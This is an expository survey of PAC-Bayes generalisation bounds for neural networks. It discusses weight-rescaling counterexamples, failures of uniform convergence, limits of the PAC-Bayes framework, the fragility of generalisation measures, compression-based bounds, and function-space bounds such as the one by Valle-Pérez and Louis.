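*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that, under most definitions of flatness, rescaling the weights around a ReLU unit can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without changing the function. Sharpness defined in these ways therefore cannot by itself determine how well a function generalises.

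This rescaling changes the KL divergence in a PAC-Bayes bound. Each hidden unit of the 600-unit network has 784 incoming weights and one outgoing weight. If the posterior for one unit's weights equals their prior, which is centred on the starting values with a standard deviation of 0.05, those weights add nothing to the divergence. Suppose the incoming weights are then multiplied by 10 and the outgoing weight is divided by 10, with the noise scaled by the same factors. Every draw of the weights computes the same function as before, but each incoming weight now adds about 67 nats, 47 from the larger noise and 20 from the shift of the mean. The unit's total is about 52,000 nats, enough to make the certificate worse than guessing.

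KL divergence does not depend on the choice of coordinates, whereas *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) points out that flatness does. Rescaling the prior in the same way would therefore cancel the increase, but the prior has to stay where it was fixed before training. A new search could also reduce the divergence, by shrinking the noise or even undoing the rescaling.

The two posteriors give the same distribution over functions, so the original bound holds for both. A high bound may therefore only mean that the posterior over weights has a large KL divergence from the prior.

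More careful definitions of flatness have not solved the problem. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* notes that rescaling neurons separately can still change the normalised measures proposed so far. Other counterexamples do not depend on rescaling. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks. In some cases, they found that flatness provably implies generalisation. In others, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and so do the networks found by algorithms that minimise sharpness. In the remaining cases, such bad networks exist but the algorithms still find good ones, so something other than flatness must explain their success. The 2017 certificate is not open to the same counterexamples, because it also requires the posterior to be close to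 the prior. The proof depends on this extra condition, so flatness alone is not the explanation.

### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter list five things that a bound should do if it is to explain generalisation:

- be small, ideally below 1;
- depend on width and depth in the same way as the actual error;
- apply to the network that SGD returned, without modification;
- rise with the share of random labels;
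- fall with more training data as fast as the actual error does.

They knew of no bound that met even the first four criteria. The 2017 bound is below 1 and distinguishes networks trained on true labels from those trained on random labels, but it increases with network width and applies to a modified network.

Their experiments concern the requirement about training data. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, using SGD with a batch size of one, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell as 1/m^0.43, where m is the number of training images. The distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and two well-known norm-based bounds grew as m^0.68. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

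Growth in the distance also affects PAC-Bayes bounds. If the prior variance is fixed, the distance term in the KL divergence grows like the square of the distance, or m^0.8, so dividing it by m leaves a term that falls only like 1/m^0.2. With ten times as many images, this term would fall by about 37%, while the test error would fall by 63%. The 2017 search can move the weights back towards the start, so its certificate could do better than this. But when Ujváry and colleagues increased the number of images from 30,000 to 60,000, their mean-field certificate stayed at about 0.16.

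### A linear classifier that defeats uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter blame uniform convergence, the underlying technique, and prove that it fails in three settings: a linear classifier, a wide ReLU network and an infinitely wide network with exponential activations. In a numerical example of the linear case, each input has two parts, a signal and noise. The signal is the label (+1 or −1) times a fixed vector of squared length 0.01, and the noise is 40,000 Gaussian coordinates with a total squared length of about 4. The algorithm multiplies each of 100 training inputs by its label and adds up the results to get the weights.

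We can now calculate the score for the correct label, which is positive when the classifier is right:

- On a new input, the signal contributes 1 and the noise about ±0.2. The classifier is wrong about three times in ten million.
- On a training input, the score is about 5, because the weights contain that input's own noise, which contributes another 4.
- On a training input with the sign of its noise reversed, the score is about 1 − 4 = −3, so the classifier is wrong.

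The noise is symmetric, so the reversed training set is as likely as the original. For almost every training set, the algorithm could therefore have learned, from another set, a classifier that has a true error near zero but gets every example in the first set wrong. Uniform convergence requires training error and true error to be close for every classifier the algorithm might return. For this classifier they differ by almost 1, even though all the classifiers the algorithm might return have a true error near zero.

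This disagreement is in the harmless direction, since the training error is too high rather than too low. PAC-Bayes bounds are usually stated as limits on the harmful direction only, so one might hope that they escape. Nagarajan and Kolter report that they are nearly vacuous in these settings as well, and the binary KL version of the theorem shows how this can happen. Suppose a posterior stays so close to the learned weights that it gets the whole reversed set wrong, and let ε be its true error. The theorem holds for the reversed set too, with probability at least 1 − δ, and there it requires

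budget ≥ kl(1 ‖ ε) = ln(1/ε).

The budget depends only on the posterior, the prior and the number of examples, so it is just as large for the original training set. If the error on that set is 0, the certificate is 1 − exp(−budget), which is at least 1 − ε, so the certificate worsens as the classifier improves.

This argument holds for every prior fixed without the data. It does not cover posteriors that discard the noise in the weights, although these describe a different classifier from the one that training returned. Nagarajan and Kolter also say that uniform convergence may still work for gradient descent with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay. The theorem concerns constructed data, so it does not prove that the technique fails on MNIST. However, Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, lists the 2017 bound among those based on uniform convergence.

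*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* partly answers this argument with a version of the example in which the steps shrink. In that version, a prior learned from the early training examples makes the bound nonvacuous. The later training examples add little noise to the weights, so reversing their noise affects the scores much less. A data-dependent prior can therefore defeat the argument, but only when the steps shrink in this way.

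### An easy problem without a PAC-Bayes guarantee

Livni and Moran (2020), in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework*, found a failure in an even simpler problem. The inputs are numbers, and the correct label is 1 above some unknown threshold and 0 otherwise. A short proof shows that the problem is easy. A learner can place its threshold just below the smallest training example with label 1, so that it errs only on numbers between the true threshold and that example. With 100 training examples, its true error exceeds 3% less than 5% of the time, because all 100 would have to miss a region with a probability of at least 3%.

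The PAC-Bayes theorem cannot give such a guarantee for every distribution. *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) restates the result for thresholds on a line with n points. For a given sample size, choose any number N, however large. If n is large enough, then for every learning algorithm there is a distribution, with labels that some threshold fits perfectly, such that for any prior P,

> with probability at least 1/16 over the sample, KL(Q‖P) > N or the true error of Q is above 1/4.

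The distribution depends on the algorithm but not on the prior, so even a prior chosen with full knowledge of the distribution does not help. The posteriors the algorithm learns from different samples differ too much for any one prior to be close to most of them.

*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* extends the result to every class with an infinite *Littlestone dimension*, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner that sees examples one at a time. Such a class contains arbitrarily long lists of thresholds. Neural networks with real-valued inputs and weights form such a class, so no algorithm for training them can have a good PAC-Bayes guarantee for every distribution the networks can fit.

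The theorem rules out PAC-Bayes as a complete theory of what is learnable, but it has very little bearing on whether the bound is informative for a network trained on real images. With a uniform prior over n thresholds, the KL divergence never exceeds ln n. If a computer stores each input as a 32-bit number, there are at most about 4.3 billion thresholds, so the divergence is at most about 22 nats. A certificate for 55,000 images is no better than chance once the divergence reaches 38,000 nats, and the line would need more than 10^16,000 points to exceed that. The theorem also doesn't apply to priors learned from data, though in the extreme case where the posterior equals the prior, the guarantee is just a held-out bound.

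According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), the reviewers' main objection was that the paper criticised a version of the bound that was far from the tightest. Livni and Moran answered that Seeger's version can fail too, as one would expect, since a sharper inequality does not limit the KL divergence.

### Can any bound be tight everywhere?

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that, in the overparameterised setting, no bound computed only from the training set and the learned network can be close to the true error for all algorithms and all distributions at once.

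In two imaginary worlds, the same two-class network has fitted the same small training set. In one, it also classifies all other images correctly. In the other, coin tosses decided the labels of those images, so its error there is about 0.5. A formula that uses only the training set and the network gives the same number in both worlds, so it must be off by about 0.25 or more in at least one of them. Using knowledge of the algorithm helps only partly, because if an algorithm does well on some distributions, no bound for it can be tight on all distributions.

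The result applies to PAC-Bayes bounds with a fixed prior, because they belong to the restricted kind. But a bound can be useful without being tight for every distribution. A prior favours some kinds of function, and the bound can be tight when functions of those kinds fit the data. The theorem implies that a tight bound must rest on an assumption of this sort about the data or the algorithm. To explain generalisation, we also need to know why the assumption holds for real images, which the bound cannot explain.

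### Comparing measures across thousands of networks

A numerically poor bound might still rank networks correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying common hyperparameters, and computed more than 40 measures, some from theoretical bounds and some from earlier experiments. They wanted to find measures that might be causally related to generalisation, not merely correlated with it because both depend on something like network size. Such comparisons often check only whether the measure and the network's generalisation move in the same direction when one setting changes.

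Some generalisation measures failed surprisingly, and others looked promising. PAC-Bayes measures have a good reputation, and *Position* describes one of them as widely regarded as among the most reliable. In 2020, Dziugaite, Roy and colleagues argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* that a measure should be judged by its worst performance across changes to the network or its training, instead of its average. A measure that is right whenever the width changes and wrong whenever the learning rate changes may have a good average, but it is not a plausible cause of generalisation. No measure in these studies accounts for generalisation under every change.

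These rankings do not directly test the 2017 method, because the measures are formulas that one evaluates on an ordinary trained network. The one with the good reputation is

√((‖w‖²/(4σ²) + ln(n/δ) + 10)/n),

where ‖w‖ is the distance of the weights from zero, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and n is the number of training examples. There is no search for a better posterior. In the experiments of *Position*, the values with 10,000 examples were between about 3.6 and 13, so they are useful only for comparing networks.

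### Measures that change when the error does not

*Position* argues that many measures computed from trained networks are fragile, meaning that small changes to training can greatly change the measure, or even reverse its trend, while hardly affecting the network's test error. The main experiments use ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network.

The test of training settings changes only the optimiser or the learning rate. On Fashion-MNIST, the path norm under SGD with momentum started at about 100,000 and fell steadily with more data. Under Adam with the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and both fell and rose, although the two optimisers gave similar test errors. The PAC-Bayes measures were less sensitive to the training settings, but their curves also changed shape.

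Another test is to track the measures after the network has fitted all its training labels. Several PAC-Bayes measures kept rising slowly under Adam even though the test error had settled, but they stayed flat under SGD with momentum.

The remaining test makes the data harder, and the PAC-Bayes measure above did badly on it. The measure was nearly identical for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the test errors clearly differed. As the share of wrong labels increased, it rose from 3.6 to 4.7 under Adam with a learning rate of 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.001 it dipped slightly and rose again, staying near 8, and under SGD it stayed between 12 and 13. Changing the optimiser therefore affected the measure far more than corrupting the labels did.

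*Position* also measures fragility directly by comparing pairs of runs whose test errors differ by at most one percentage point. The runs cover two data sets, three architectures, seven learning rates, two optimisers and two stopping rules, with eight random seeds each. The table converts the published scores into the factor by which a measure typically differs between the two runs in a pair.

| Measure | Typical factor |
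|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1.0 |
| PAC-Bayes, centred at zero, noise scaled to each weight | 1.1 |
| PAC-Bayes, centred at zero | 1.7 |
| PAC-Bayes, centred at the initial weights | 2.6 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |

The number of weights gets a perfect score for stability but explains nothing, so stability is not enough to show that a measure explains generalisation. The measure centred at the initial weights is less stable than the one centred at zero, even though moving the centre to the initial weights made the 2017 bounds work. A choice that lowers the bound therefore does not necessarily make it a better guide to which network generalises.

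A final experiment is similar to Dinh and colleagues' rescaling argument. In some networks with normalisation layers, multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. *Position* proves that a suitable schedule of rising learning rates makes the weights of such a network grow exponentially while it computes the same function at every step. In this experiment, the PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error stayed near 10%. The choice of learning rates during training can therefore have the same effect as rescaling the weights afterwards.

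*Position* accepts that optimisers select different functions and that a good measure should respond to them, but it objects to measures that change when the error and the predictions stay almost the same. This is a serious criticism of any measure offered as the cause of generalisation. It matters less for a certificate, which only has to be a sufficient condition. The 2017 search might also remove some of the instability by adjusting the means and the noise, but *Position* did not run these tests on the optimised 2017 certificate.

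### Is compressibility the explanation?

Lotfi and colleagues make the strongest explanatory claim for a PAC-Bayes bound. They write that compression alone is enough to explain many generalisation properties of neural networks. Their evidence is that compressed size responds to changes in the right direction:

- Networks trained on CIFAR-10 compress well, but not when the pixels or the labels are shuffled.
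- Starting from a pretrained network gives a smaller file and a lower bound.
- On rotated digits, networks with built-in rotation symmetry have lower bounds than networks without it.
- Large models compress much further than earlier work had suggested, which helps to explain why extra weights do little harm.

This is better evidence than a single low certificate because it compares cases in which generalisation differs. It also avoids using a prior already trained on the task, which is why Lotfi and colleagues consider bounds with data-free priors more informative about generalisation.

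*Position* tested these compression bounds and reports two problems. First, the compressed network has a large training error, which rises towards its test error as the number of training images grows. Most of the bound therefore comes from errors that the compression introduced, whereas ordinary networks often reach a training error near zero. Second, the KL divergence hardly changes with the amount of data for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, which *Position* takes as a sign that the complexity term does not reflect how hard the learning problem is.

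The criticism of the training error seems right. The bound explains why a compressed network does about as well on new images as on its training images, but not why the ordinary network does so much better than the compressed one.

The flat KL divergence is weaker evidence. The number of trainable coordinates largely sets the file size, and *Position* kept that number fixed while varying the data, so a nearly constant file size is unsurprising. A constant divergence is also not a defect in itself, because the theorem divides it by the number of examples, n, and the complexity term therefore still shrinks in proportion to 1/n. When Lotfi and colleagues chose the number of coordinates separately for each data set, the files did grow with difficulty, and the CIFAR-100 file was about ten times as large as the MNIST file. Compressibility is a plausible part of the explanation, but the claim that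 it suffices is too strong while the compressed networks make so many more errors.

### Functions in place of weights

The bound by Valle-Pérez and Louis did best in *Position*. It uses the probability that a network with random weights fits all the training labels. The bound rose steadily with the share of wrong labels, ranked MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly, and tracked the different rates at which their errors fell with more data. Rescaling a trained network's weights cannot change the bound, because it depends on functions rather than on the weights that represent them.

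An experiment with shuffled pixels shows what the bound can detect. Applying the same shuffle to every MNIST image makes no difference to a fully connected network, whose architecture ignores which pixels are neighbours, but it hurts a convolutional network, which relies on local patterns. Giving each image its own random shuffle destroys the usable signal for both.

| Network | Pixels | Test error | Estimated bound |
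|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Original | about 0.03 | 0.142 |
| Fully connected | One fixed shuffle | about 0.03 | 0.142 |
| Fully connected | Independent shuffles | 0.49–0.50 | 0.532 |
| ResNet-50 | Original | 0.014–0.025 | 0.101 |
| ResNet-50 | One fixed shuffle | 0.041–0.060 | 0.170 |
| ResNet-50 | Independent shuffles | 0.44–0.46 | 0.504 |

The estimate changes with how well the architecture matches the data, and it changes in the right direction in every row. In the same experiment, the path norm for ResNet-50 ranged from 0.016 to 3,375 depending on the optimiser and the stopping rule.

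The estimate contains no information about the optimiser, yet it follows the main trends in test error. This suggests that in these cases, much of the explanation lies in which functions the architecture makes likely before training, and that SGD mainly has to preserve this bias. If so, broad regions near the SGD solution may result from the same bias, since a function that many settings of the weights can produce will tend to occupy a large volume of weight space.

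For the same reason, the estimate cannot explain any difference that training makes. Finite-width networks sometimes do better than the infinitely wide limit on which the estimate is based, especially when they learn useful features from the data, and no bound of this kind yet accounts for the improvement. *Position* concedes that the estimate may be stable partly because it leaves out factors that matter in practice, and proposes looking for measures of functions that also reflect training and can be computed for modern networks.
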